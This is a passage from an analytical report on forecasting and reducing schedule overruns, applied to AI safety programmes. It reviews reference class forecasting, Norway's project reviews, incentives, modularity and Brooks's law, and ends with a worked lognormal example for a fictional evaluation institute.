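Here m is the average schedule ratio of the class, g is the planner's guess, and r is the correlation between past guesses and results. Suppose past projects averaged 1.4 and a team expects to finish on time, a ratio of 1.0. If r is 0.5, the corrected ratio is 1.2. If past guesses had no relation to results, r is 0 and the team should use 1.4. Few organisations have kept the records needed to calculate r, so most planners who use this method skip this step and treat the new project as typical.

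Britain was the first country to make the method compulsory. The Treasury required it for large projects from 2003, but the Department for Transport applied it only to costs (Park, 2021, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*). The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), which Oxford Global Projects prepared, introduced uplifts for transport schedules. The table shows its schedule uplifts at the final business case, when the government decides to build, along with figures from a study in Hong Kong.

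| Reference class | Projects timed | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% |
| IT, all countries | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |
| IT, Britain only | 36 | 51% | 140% |
| Hong Kong roads, first approval | up to 22 | 26% | 75% |
| Hong Kong roads, final approval | up to 25 | 8% | 26% |

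The two rows for IT show how much a forecast depends on the reference class. A 12-month software plan would have a P50 of month 12 and a P80 of month 19 under the international figures, but a P50 of month 18 and a P80 of month 29 under the British ones. UK government guidance recommends international data only where there are fewer than 20 British projects, so a British planner would use the longer times.

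Average delays in the British update are 28% for rail and 20% for roads, compared with 45% and 38% in the figures Flyvbjerg's group published earlier. The update uses a different sample and excludes the most extreme 5% of projects at each end from its averages. Trimming makes an average more stable, but a planner who relies on it will underestimate how long the worst projects take.

The Hong Kong figures come from *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016), which measured delays on 25 road projects, each costing more than HK$100 million, from several stages of approval. A project with an eight-year plan at the first approval has an even chance of finishing within about ten years and an 80% chance of finishing within 14. At the final approval, when builders can start work, a project with four years left in its plan has an even chance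 of finishing within 4.3 years and an 80% chance of finishing within five. Delays got shorter as construction approached but no less common, since about eight in ten of the completion dates set at the first approval were too early, as were nine in ten of those set at the last.

British planners seem to learn less as a project develops. The P50 uplift for each type of project is the same at all three stages of the business case, and only the P80 uplift changes. The UK government report suggests that planners become attached to their first estimate and adjust it too little as they get more information. If so, a date announced early in a safety programme could stay too optimistic even after the team had worked out the details.

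### Has it worked?

Park compared British projects before and after the Treasury's rule. An earlier review of 50 large public projects had found an average cost overrun of 38%. The average was 5% for 39 transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019.

Much of this fall occurred because Park measured the later projects against budgets that already included an allowance for overruns. Suppose a project has a basic estimate of £100 million and costs £138 million. If the government raises the budget to £131 million before work starts, the overrun drops from 38% to 5%, although the project costs the same. A finance ministry still benefits, because it now knows roughly what its projects will cost in total. But correcting the average did not make individual forecasts precise, just as it had not for Buehler's students. The 39 projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with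 a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

The two groups of British projects also differ in type, since the earlier one covered many kinds of public project and 35 of the 39 later ones were roads.

Park's comparison with the United States avoids some of these problems. British transport budgets were set to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of them were. American planners used simulation to set budgets with an intended 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% were. The American shortfall is too large to be explained by chance. The British result could be, since 39 projects with accurate 50% budgets would do at least that well about one time in ten. It may also mean that the uplifts were too generous. A British transport official quoted by Flyvbjerg and colleagues said in 2012 that they had turned out "too high against the actual delivery".

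None of this evidence shows that project dates became more accurate. Schedule performance did not improve across 113 large public projects built in Britain and the United States between 1999 and 2018. We would expect this if the British government was correcting budgets but not schedules.

In the Hong Kong study's own test, also of costs, Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out one project at a time, calculated uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether they would have covered the omitted project's overrun. The P50 uplift was enough for 9 of the 18 projects and the P80 uplift for 14. Almost any data would have produced similar results, so the test doesn't show whether the uplifts work. In any list of 18 different overruns, exactly nine are smaller than the median of the other 17, and the P80 count will always be close to 14. A useful test would apply the uplifts to projects that started later.

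### Tests on dates

Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam ran the most direct test on schedules in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy what makes two projects similar, then used the six best answers to sort 52 finished projects into classes. They corrected each project's original forecast by the average error of its class and compared the result with the actual outcome.

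The correction made time forecasts 4.3 percentage points more accurate on average, and cost forecasts 2.6 points. Matching projects on one property improved time forecasts by 2.2 points, matching on five improved them by 6.9, and matching on six by 6.6. Adding a further margin to allow for the spread of past errors made time forecasts 6.4 points less accurate than the uncorrected ones. A planner may still want such a margin in a public commitment, because missing the date may do more harm than finishing early. But a P80 date, which has an 80% chance of being met, is a poor estimate of when the work will probably finish.

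These results are preliminary, and an improvement of four points is small compared with the 20% to 50% delays typical of large projects. They are field evidence because the projects were real, but the forecasts were retrospective, so nobody had to defend a later date to a sponsor and no team could change its behaviour in response to the forecast.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with simulation and earned value management on real project data. Earned value management updates the finish date according to how much of the planned work the team has done so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both time and cost. The British government's review describes the experiment as covering 56 construction projects, while *Reference class forecasting*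 (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes only one. Both report that the method was the most accurate only when the past projects closely resembled the new one, so the result may not extend to safety work with no close precedent.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on reference class forecasting and found the results generally positive but mixed. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for the method, because the road agency's existing forecasts were already good. For nine American nuclear power plants, traditional estimates of decommissioning costs sometimes did better at moderate confidence levels, while reference class forecasting tended to do better at high ones. The review also cites a 2017 literature survey that found no statistically sound experiments on the method outside engineering projects.

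Some of the evidence for the method is weaker than it sounds. The UK government review credits it with raising the chance of finishing on time, based on studies of nine or ten offshore wind farms. The recommendation in those studies was to extend the schedule by 30%. Any project is more likely to meet a later deadline, so the higher chance doesn't show that the method picked the right extension.

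The British review also describes a political forecasting tournament. Among 399 forecasters, those trained in probabilistic reasoning, including the use of comparison classes, made more accurate predictions. But they were forecasting world events, so the tournament didn't test whether the training reduces people's optimism about their own plans.

### How the method fails

Politics can keep reference class forecasting from working. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed the budgeting of a Danish public project worth billions of kroner and found that the method did not make its cost estimates more accurate. He argues that the people who produce an estimate, and the tools they use, always shape it to make a project look worthwhile, so attempts to remove bias are "futile". One case can't establish that, and he seems to go too far given the British budgets,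 but the case does show that a government can follow the procedure and still get a bad estimate.

Sponsors who expect an uplift can also cheat by submitting a lower estimate to begin with, according to several papers cited by Cantarelli and colleagues. If a funder adds 50% to every schedule, a team that wants to promise 12 months need only submit eight. If the work would really take 18 months, the funder would end up with the same optimistic date it had before adopting the method. The funder could catch this by comparing each team's estimates with its results, but only after several projects.

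Double counting makes forecast dates too late. The British cost uplifts apply to a basic estimate with no allowance for risk. If a team has already added a safety margin and the funder then applies the full uplift, the plan covers the same risk twice. Overestimates can also block worthwhile projects. A study of 57 hydropower projects, also summarised by Cantarelli and colleagues, found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs.

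The method doesn't work when a project is too new to have comparable predecessors. Locatelli considers it inapplicable to nuclear plants with radically different designs. The Swedish official was less strict, and treated overruns on ordinary transport projects as a minimum for nuclear dismantling. That seems the better approach for a new kind of AI test, because the alternative is usually the team's own guess.

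Added time may also become the new target. According to Parkinson's law, work expands to fill the time available. Suppose a team has a 12-month plan and its manager adds 26%, which gives about 15 months. If the team treats month 15 as its new deadline, starts more slowly and then overruns by the usual 26%, it will finish around month 19, about four months later than it would have without the added time.

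Flyvbjerg and colleagues looked for this effect in Hong Kong's budgets and found no strong evidence, since half the projects spent less than their first approved estimate. They think this result might be specific to Hong Kong, and they did not check whether teams used up spare time. Time may be harder to protect than money, because a manager can keep unspent funds in a separate account, but a team can use up spare weeks just by working slowly. For budgets, they suggest splitting the reserve so that contract managers control a small part, the project manager a little more, and senior officials the rest. A safety team could do something similar by working towards its original date while telling outsiders the P80 date, though this will fail if the team learns to rely on the later date.

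### Simulating the schedule

A planner can also forecast a finish date with Monte Carlo simulation. The planner gives each task a range of possible durations and records which tasks must wait for others. A computer picks a random duration from each task's range, works out when the project would finish, and repeats this thousands of times. If 80% of the simulated projects finish by month 20, P80 is month 20.

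Estimating the probability of each finish date corrects a mistake in ordinary schedules. Suppose a release has to wait for a test and a set of safeguards, and each has an even chance of being ready by month 12. An ordinary schedule would put the release in month 12, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is 25%.

However, the ranges usually come from the people who made the plan, so an optimistic team gets an optimistic simulation. The British government's review calls simulation a "semi outside view" for this reason. Planners can also go wrong by treating tasks as independent. If n tasks follow one another, each with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

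σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If 16 independent tasks average one month each, with a standard deviation of half a month, their total has a standard deviation of two months and a P80 of about 17.7 months. If the correlation between tasks is 0.2, perhaps because the same staff shortage slows them all, the standard deviation doubles to four months and P80 rises to about 19.4 months. The spread grows because tasks that finish late are less likely to be offset by others that finish early.

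NASA has the best-known rule based on this technique. Since 2009 it has generally set the budgets and dates of its larger projects at a 70% joint confidence level, which means a 70% chance that the project will meet both its budget and its date. This is stricter than requiring a 70% chance of meeting each one separately. If cost and time were unrelated, a project would need about an 84% chance of meeting each, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. Late projects tend to cost more, so the chance needed for each is between 70% and 84%.

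Results since then suggest that the dates may be less safe than the rule implies. Of the five NASA projects described earlier that flew between July 2025 and August 2026, two were early and three were 34 to 45 months late. If each had an independent 70% chance of being on time, the chance that no more than two would be on time is about 16%. Five projects are too few to reject the rule, but the size of the delays suggests that the simulations missed large risks. The American transport budgets in Park's study, which also came from simulations aiming at 70%, provide similar evidence. None of this field evidence suggests that simulation alone removes optimism.

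Simulation can still expose a bad date, such as the Webb telescope's March 2021 launch, but NASA kept that date anyway.

### Listing the parts and imagining failure

Breaking a task into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, is the simplest of the five methods. The planner lists every step, estimates how long each will take and adds up the estimates. This should help when people would otherwise forget steps. Someone planning to build a test, for example, may think of writing the questions but overlook the weeks needed to recruit graders, fix the software and repeat a failed run.

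In five experiments, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested whether people estimate a task's duration more accurately after listing its parts (*If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, 2004). The tasks included holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. People who listed the parts first gave longer, less biased estimates, and the effect was larger for more complicated tasks. This evidence of better accuracy comes mainly from the laboratory and covers tasks that take hours or days.

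The benefit of unpacking probably doesn't extend to large projects, because their planners already list the parts. The construction schedules in Vazquez's study each had at least 1,000 activities, and construction projects still run late. A list can't include a problem that nobody has thought of. Working through it also keeps attention on the plan, and Buehler's students were already giving the plan most of their attention. Unpacking is therefore most useful to a small team that has only a rough idea of the work.

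In a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that the project has already failed. Each person writes down why, and the team collects the reasons and revises the plan. Treating failure as a fact makes it easier to voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem technique in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and had them assess it in different ways. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. But participants in this laboratory experiment had no finish date to predict, so the results don't show whether their lower confidence was more accurate.

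Most of the thesis students Buehler studied missed even their worst-case dates, which suggests a limit to how much imagining failure can improve a forecast. The students did not do a premortem, since they didn't list causes of failure or revise a plan. But a premortem may also be more useful for finding a weakness that the team can fix than for estimating how late the project will be.

### Betting on deadlines

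A prediction market lets people trade contracts whose value depends on what happens. For example, a company might issue a contract that pays $1 if a test is ready by 1 September. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. A manager can use contracts for several dates to estimate the chance of finishing by each one. If the September contract trades at 50 cents and the December contract at 80 cents, P50 is September and P80 is December.

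Prediction markets could improve deadline forecasts because junior staff often know that a project is in trouble before their managers admit it. Anonymous trading lets them act on that knowledge and rewards them for being right. *Prediction Markets* (2004), by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, describes a trial at Siemens in which an internal market correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, although the company's usual planning tools suggested it could still be met. This is field evidence that a market can forecast a date more accurately than those tools, but it comes from one project.

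In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. The markets were more accurate than the companies' own experts at all three, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%. Many of the questions were about things such as sales, so the result applies only loosely to project dates. Google's market also had an optimistic bias, which suggests that employees' hopes affect their trades. Biases generally shrank as traders gained experience.

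Prediction markets would be hard to run in small teams, because a project that only eight people understand may have too few traders to produce a meaningful price. Someone who bets on a delay also has a reason to cause one, though small stakes reduce the temptation. A price that implies a 30% chance of finishing on time may embarrass a manager who has just publicly promised the date, so managers may prefer not to have a market.

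### How the methods compare

The table ranks the methods by how strong the evidence is that they make forecasts more accurate.

| Method | Main evidence | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | 52 past projects, experiments with students, British transport budgets | Mostly field | Reduces bias, but single dates remain uncertain |
| Prediction markets | One Siemens project, markets at three other companies | Field | More accurate than company forecasts, with few tests on deadlines |
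| Breaking a task into parts | Five experiments on everyday tasks | Mainly laboratory | More accurate for short tasks |
| Simulating the schedule | American transport budgets, five NASA projects | Field | No clear gain, and results fell short of the stated confidence |
| Premortem | One experiment on a flu plan | Laboratory | Lowers confidence, with no test of accuracy |

No AI company or regulator is publicly known to use any of these methods to set dates for safety work. Anthropic came closest by stating high or moderate confidence in some of its Roadmap goals, but it did not explain how it chose the dates or compare them with past projects. The experts and skilled forecasters who predicted the results of the novice biology trial estimated success rates, not a finish date.

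Secrecy and small teams would make it difficult for many of these organisations to run a prediction market, but reference class forecasting needs little more than a list of planned and actual dates. Anthropic already publishes such a list, but it has only six finished goals with a schedule ratio, and the UK government guidance treats 20 projects as a minimum.

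## Which ways of running a project have reduced delay?

Contracts that reward speed have the clearest record of getting work finished sooner. Dividing a project into small repeated units probably helps too, but projects that can be divided this way may be easier to begin with. Norway's compulsory outside reviews have kept most large public projects within budget, though many still finish late. Adding people to a late project can delay it further. Optimistic dates seem to speed up short tasks more than long ones.

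### Norway's compulsory reviews

Norway had a series of scandals over large public projects in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2000 its finance ministry began requiring outside consultants to check cost estimates before parliament approved a large project, as Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) explain in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*. The ministry added an earlier check in 2005. The rules now cover projects expected to cost more than 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects, according to the Concept Research Programme's *The State Project Model for large investment projects*. The finance ministry funds the Concept programme, which has produced most of the evidence on the checks.

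The table, based on figures from Welde (2025), in *In search of success*, compares the two checks.

| | First gate (QA1) | Second gate (QA2) |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the cabinet allows detailed planning | Before parliament funds the project |
| What reviewers check | The need for the project, and the costs and benefits of genuinely different solutions | The cost estimate, risks, budget and contract strategy |
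| Average time | 290 days | 195 days |
| Average cost of the review | €0.27 million | €0.23 million |
| Rejected or put on hold afterwards | 71 of 128 projects | 29 of 237 projects |

At the second gate, the consultants make their own cost estimate. Parliament usually sets the budget slightly below the P85 cost, which has an 85% chance of being enough. The agency running the project works to the lower P50 cost and needs its ministry's permission to exceed it.

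Final costs have stayed fairly close to these figures. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports that about 95 finished projects cost an average of 4.8% less than their budgets, and 74% stayed within budget. The average cost was 4.4% above the P50 target, which 41% of projects met.

The record on time is weaker. Welde and Bukkestein's *Til rett tid* covers 113 reviewed projects that finished between 2005 and 2021. The average delay was 11 months and the median was two. It found that 55% of the projects were late, about 30% by at least a year and one in ten by more than three years. Most civilian roads, railways and buildings finished on time, but defence and IT projects were at least two years late on average. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) found that about a third of 111 projects met their targets for both cost and time.

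Norwegian planners take less care over dates than over costs. Welde and Bukkestein found that target dates rarely included a month, and interviewees told them that some time estimates were pure guesswork. The true delays are probably longer than reported, because they interpreted vague targets generously and left out unfinished projects. But the average delay has fallen over time.

A comparison with Denmark also suggests that Norway's reviews limit cost overruns better than delays. *PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025) reports an average cost overrun of 2% for 13 large public IT projects in Norway, against 110% for eight older Danish projects and 80% for six newer ones. Average delays were similar, at 29 months in Norway and 25 and 31 months in the two Danish groups. These are draft figures from small samples, and the newer Danish projects also had outside review.

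Even the good record on costs may not be entirely due to the reviews. Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the scheme with 22 from after it began. The average went from 13% over budget to 11% under. They conclude that the road authorities had started padding their estimates, since costs came only 3% below the consultants' figures. But they measured overruns against P85 budgets, which only 15% of projects should exceed, so the typical project should come in under budget. About 27% of the later projects still went over, so the budgets were not obviously too generous. The road agency had also begun using probabilities in its cost estimates in the mid-1990s, before the reviews started, which may account for some of the improvement.

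British reviewers check projects at up to six gates. Klakegg, Williams and Shiferaw explain in *Taming the ‘trolls’* that these reviewers could at first only advise and kept their findings confidential, whereas Norway publishes its reviews. In *Assurance for high risk projects* (2010), the National Audit Office criticised the British system because it had no enforceable mandate and relied on checks at single points in time. The government created a stronger review body the following year. Klakegg and colleagues found better planning and smaller cost overruns across Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, but warned that the effect may wear off quickly. Welde's list of recent Norwegian problems includes a life sciences building that is 84% over budget.

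An AI company could use a lighter version of Norway's two reviews for its safety programmes. Before it commits to a research goal, outsiders would check whether anyone has a plausible method and a clear definition of success. Before it announces a finish date, they would compare that date with how long similar work has taken. Judging by Norway's record, the company should ask reviewers explicitly about dates, because a careful check of costs doesn't guarantee that a project finishes on time. Norway's reviews take 9% and 6% of a project's delivery time on average. Together, that would be just under two months of a 12-month plan, although teams can often do other preparation meanwhile. If the company also published the reviewers' date, its managers could not quietly drop an unwelcome forecast the way Kahneman's textbook team did.

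### Rewards and penalties

Penalties can encourage accurate forecasts, but only if they apply to errors in both directions. Suppose a forecaster loses a points for each month a project finishes after the forecast date, and b points for each month it finishes before. The forecaster's expected loss is lowest for the date that the project has the following probability of meeting:

a/(a + b)

If lateness and earliness are penalised equally, the forecaster therefore does best by giving an honest P50. If lateness is penalised four times as heavily as earliness, the best forecast is P80. If only lateness is penalised, b is zero, and the forecaster should name a date so late that nobody could miss it. These penalties suit independent forecasters better than the team doing the work, because the team could avoid a penalty for finishing early by holding back a finished result.

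Rewarding speed can make forecasts worse. In *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions* (1997), Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald found that people were more overoptimistic about a task when they could earn money by finishing it quickly. Checking forecasts for accuracy may not be enough on its own, since it made no difference to Buehler's students.

Incentives for speed can make work faster. *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) examines highway contracts in California, some of which required builders to bid a number of days as well as a price, and to pay a penalty for each day they went over. These contracts finished 30% to 40% faster than otherwise similar ones, and the benefit to drivers exceeded the extra cost. Because the builders had also promised shorter schedules, the figure doesn't show how much less they overran them.

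This approach would be riskier for safety research. An inspector can check a finished road, but a bonus for finishing a safety test early might lead to a worse test. Such bonuses would make more sense for work that outsiders can easily check, such as installing security equipment. Harsh penalties have drawbacks too. Locatelli cites Edward Merrow, who studied 318 industrial megaprojects and listed a "blame culture" and excessive pressure on project managers among the main causes of overruns.

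### Many small units instead of one large one

A modular project consists of many small units that builders can make repeatedly. On a solar farm, for example, workers install the same panels thousands of times, and the farm can start generating power before it is finished. A nuclear reactor is closer to the opposite extreme, since it produces nothing until nearly every part works.

Modular power projects, such as solar, have had much smaller overruns than nuclear plants. In *An International Comparative Assessment of Construction Cost Overruns for Electricity Infrastructure* (2014), Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent examined 401 projects. On average, nuclear plants took about 64% longer than planned and cost about 117% more. Solar projects finished roughly on schedule, with an average cost overrun of about 1%.

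Solar farms need no protection against radiation and face fewer regulations, so comparing them with nuclear plants can't show how much modularity contributes. *Nuclear Reactors' Construction Costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2015) makes a fairer comparison, among reactors in France and the United States. Reactors were built faster when fewer different designs were under construction at the same time. Costs fell with experience only when the same firm repeated the same design. Repetition therefore seems to help even with a difficult technology, though standard reactors are still far larger than solar panels.

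Small size alone is a less reliable way to reduce delay. Locatelli cites a study of 245 dams in which cost and time overruns grew with the size of the dam. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year of an IT project added 4.2 percentage points to its average cost risk. But Welde and Bukkestein found no significant link between a Norwegian project's budget and its chance of delay. They also describe a study of Norwegian defence projects in which projects planned to take two years or less had the longest delays, with a median of three years. A short plan may mean the project is small, or only that the planners were optimistic.

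A safety programme would benefit most from dividing its work into parts that are useful on their own. Suppose a team plans to build tests for five dangerous capabilities in 12 months, but the work takes 15. If it finishes one test every three months, it will have four by month 12, whereas if it develops all five together and gets them working only at the end, it will have none. Research is harder to divide this way, but a team looking for a general method of detecting deception could first publish a set of models with known flaws, which other researchers could use even if the method never worked.

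### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this rule, now known as Brooks's law, an outrageous oversimplification. New staff need training, which takes time from the people who already understand the work. Some tasks can't be divided, and communication takes more effort as the team grows. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from five people to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

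Whether extra people help depends on how much work is left. Suppose five people have 20 person-months of work remaining, enough for four months. Five newcomers join, and for two months they produce nothing while taking up half their colleagues' time. The team completes only five person-months of work in that period, but all ten people can then finish the other 15 in a month and a half. The project ends after three and a half months, two weeks sooner than without the newcomers. If only ten person-months had remained, the original team would have needed two months and the enlarged team two and a half. The extra communication needed in a larger team would delay it further in both cases.

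Later research supports this weaker version of the law. In Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulations of software projects (*Software Project Dynamics*, 1991), adding staff to a late project always increased its cost but delayed it further only when they joined near the end. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (*From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, 2016) studied 58 open-source projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. Total output can still rise when this happens, so the result supports Brooks's point about coordination but not his claim that extra people cause delay.

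A manager of a late safety project should therefore add people early, or give them separate tasks that need little explanation. AI agents may need much less training than new employees, but coordinating them can still be difficult, as the failed early attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem showed. Adding people or agents will do little to speed up a project that is waiting for a laboratory trial or a committee vote.

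### Are optimistic dates useful?

Perhaps planners should not correct their optimism at all. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967) that people underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to overcome them. The two errors can cancel out, so people start worthwhile projects they would have avoided had they known the difficulties. His examples include a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. When its bamboo supply unexpectedly died, the managers found other sources and began research into faster-growing plants.

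Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 projects in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016). He reasoned that if it was right, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs exceeded theirs. This happened in only about a fifth of the projects. Lavagnon Ika replied in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018) that Flyvbjerg had reduced a theory about creative problem-solving to a comparison of costs and benefits. Ika found more support for Hirschman in a sample of 161 World Bank projects.

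Flyvbjerg's result is good evidence that unexpected benefits don't usually make up for overruns. But a project can fail his test and still be worthwhile. If planners expect to spend $100 million for $200 million in benefits, but spend $150 million for $190 million, society still gains $40 million. We also can't tell from his data how many good projects an honest estimate would have stopped, because it leaves out projects that never began.

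Hirschman's argument is more persuasive for open-ended safety research than for a testing regime. An optimistic date might help a research team win funding for a valuable idea, and a late answer could still be useful. If a company plans a release around an optimistic date for a test, other people bear the risk when the test is late.

An optimistic date could also make people work faster, and Anthropic's public goals may have this effect. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin tested the idea in *Finishing on Time* (2010) by nudging people towards earlier or later predictions. Earlier predictions led people to finish sooner on tasks they could do in one sitting, but had little effect on when they finished longer tasks with several steps.

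Tight time limits can help with simple work. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled experiment with 54 participants, which found that people under time pressure reviewed requirements and developed software tests more efficiently, with no significant loss of quality. The paper recommends moderate pressure for limited periods on clear, well-structured tasks. Only part of the work of building a safety test fits that description.

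Deadlines for judging safety may do more harm. American law sets target dates for the Food and Drug Administration to review new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. Agency officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, a fixed release date could similarly lead evaluators to approve an AI model before they have resolved their doubts.

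Teams can also meet a tight date by cutting scope, which is less harmful if they plan and record the cuts. Teams on large Norwegian projects prepare "reduction lists" of parts they could drop if money ran short. *Scope Reductions as Tool for Cost Control in Construction Projects* (Olsson, 2015) examined 14 projects. Eight used none of the listed cuts, and the other six mostly lowered the general quality of the buildings. Olsson concluded that financial reserves worked better, and that cuts are useful only if managers can still make them late in a project. For public-sector software, *Government IT Projects* (2022) suggests that reducing scope may help projects finish on time and within budget.

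A safety team could publish a ranked list of deliverables along with its deadline, then record each cut, the reason for it and who approved it. If the team finished three of five promised tests by month 12, the record would show three on time and two missing, even if managers later declared the project complete. Anthropic did part of this when it admitted testing its alignment assessments less extensively than it had intended. Recording a cut when managers make it would be more useful, because anyone relying on the missing test would still have time to delay a release or find a substitute.

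## How can overrun data be turned into a finish date for a safety programme?

A planner can turn past overruns into a forecast by multiplying the programme's planned duration by the ratios of actual to planned duration in similar projects, then allowing for the chance of failure and for help from AI. The result is a probability of finishing by each month rather than a single date.

In the example below, a fictional institute starts work in December 2026 and plans to build tests for five dangerous AI capabilities in 24 months. The numbers marked as illustrative are also made up, but the overrun figures come from real projects.

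### Fixing the goal

The goal "Build tests for five dangerous capabilities" is too vague, because the institute could call a list of draft questions a test. A better goal is that by the end of month 24, the institute will have published a passing mark for each of five named capabilities, and an outside evaluator will have run all five tests on a leading model and published the results. (Both numbers are illustrative.) An outsider could check all of this from public documents. The institute has to publish the passing marks before the results, or it could choose marks that suit the model.

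The institute should also keep its original date as the baseline. If it later moves the date to month 30, an outsider should still count lateness from month 24. If it finishes only four tests by month 24, it has missed the goal, but it should still publish those four.

### From schedule ratios to a range of dates

Several of the reference classes described earlier could apply to a project that consists largely of writing software and getting several organisations to agree.

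| Reference class | Schedule ratio | Finish for a 24-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector IT projects, typical | 1.24 | month 30 |
| Public-sector IT projects that went over budget, typical | 1.38 | month 33 |
| IT projects with the worst cost overruns, average | 1.70 | month 41 |
| Hong Kong roads from first approval, P50 | 1.26 | month 30 |
| Hong Kong roads from first approval, P80 | 1.75 | month 42 |

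Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 1.70 covers only the projects with the worst cost overruns, so averaging it with Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 1.24 would be a mistake. Month 41 is therefore an estimate of a bad outcome, and month 30 is a better guess for the middle of the range.

To get a probability for every month, the institute needs a curve that fits these figures. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the schedule ratio follows a bell curve. It suits durations because they can't be negative but have no upper limit. The resulting distribution is lopsided. In an example from *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019), a one-week task is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks, so the median is one week but the average is 1.17 weeks. In a real dataset of software estimates, Bernhardsson found a median ratio of exactly 1.0 and an average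 of 1.81, but he warns that this one dataset may not represent software in general.

A lognormal curve has two settings: the median and the spread, σ. About 80% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre, so

P80 = P50 × e^(0.84σ), which gives σ = ln(P80/P50)/0.84

For the Hong Kong roads, the spread, σ, is ln(1.75/1.26)/0.84, or about 0.39. The UK government's schedule uplifts imply a σ of about 0.35 for rail and 0.55 for IT. The institute takes its median ratio, 1.24, from public-sector IT and its σ, 0.39, from the Hong Kong roads. This illustrative combination puts P50 at month 30 and P80 at month 41, with a 29% chance of finishing within the planned 24 months.

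The lognormal curve probably makes very long delays look too rare. Fitted to the Hong Kong P50 and P80, it implies that the roads took 36% longer than planned on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that they took 58% longer, so a few must have been much later than the curve predicts.

The institute should apply the ratio to the whole plan rather than add up median forecasts for each test. Bernhardsson calculates that if three tasks each have a median of one week and a spread of 1.0, the median for doing all three in turn is about four weeks. One of the three is quite likely to overrun badly, and the others can't finish early enough to make up for it.

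### Adding the chance of failure

The Hong Kong study covers only completed roads. That makes little difference to a road planner, because the government rarely abandons a project after the first approval, but a safety programme may fail or lose its funding. If q is the probability that it never succeeds, and F(t) is the chance that a successful programme finishes by month t, then

chance of finishing by month t = (1 − q) × F(t)

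The institute sets q, the chance that the programme never finishes, at 25%. This figure is illustrative and lies between the 6% of NASA projects cancelled after approval and the 40% of curriculum teams that never finished. The chance of finishing by month 41 then falls from 80% to 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. No date has more than a 75% chance of being met, so the programme has no P80 date.

| Chance of never succeeding (illustrative) | P50 | P80 |
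|---|---|---|
| 0% | month 30 | month 41 |
| 10% | month 31 | month 48 |
| 19% | month 33 | month 71 |
| 25% | month 35 | none |

A funder who insists on an 80% chance of success would have to make failure less likely, for example by paying two teams to try different methods, because allowing more time can't raise the chance that high. If each team had a 25% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance that both failed would be about 6%. Real teams would share some obstacles, so the benefit would be smaller.

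Uncertain projects should also fail more often, because their sponsors have good reason to give up. *σ-driven project management* (Bernhardsson, 2022) models a manager who can abandon a late project and start another of equal value. The manager should quit when the current project's chance of finishing soon falls below that of a new one. With a spread of 1.0, this happens at 3.2 times the original estimate, and 88% of projects finish before then. With a spread of 1.4, the manager should quit after only 72% of the estimated time, and 41% of projects finish before then. Bernhardsson calls the model very crude, since it assumes that a manager learns nothing about a project until it suddenly finishes.

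A manager following this rule would almost never quit at the institute's spread of 0.39. The 25% therefore has to cover other risks, such as a test that turns out not to measure the capability or a sponsor that loses interest. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team before the team's work was due.

### Updating when the programme is late

Suppose month 36 arrives and the institute is still working. The planner should discard all the outcomes in which it had already finished and rescale the rest:

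chance of still being unfinished at month t = (1 − F(t))/(1 − F(36))

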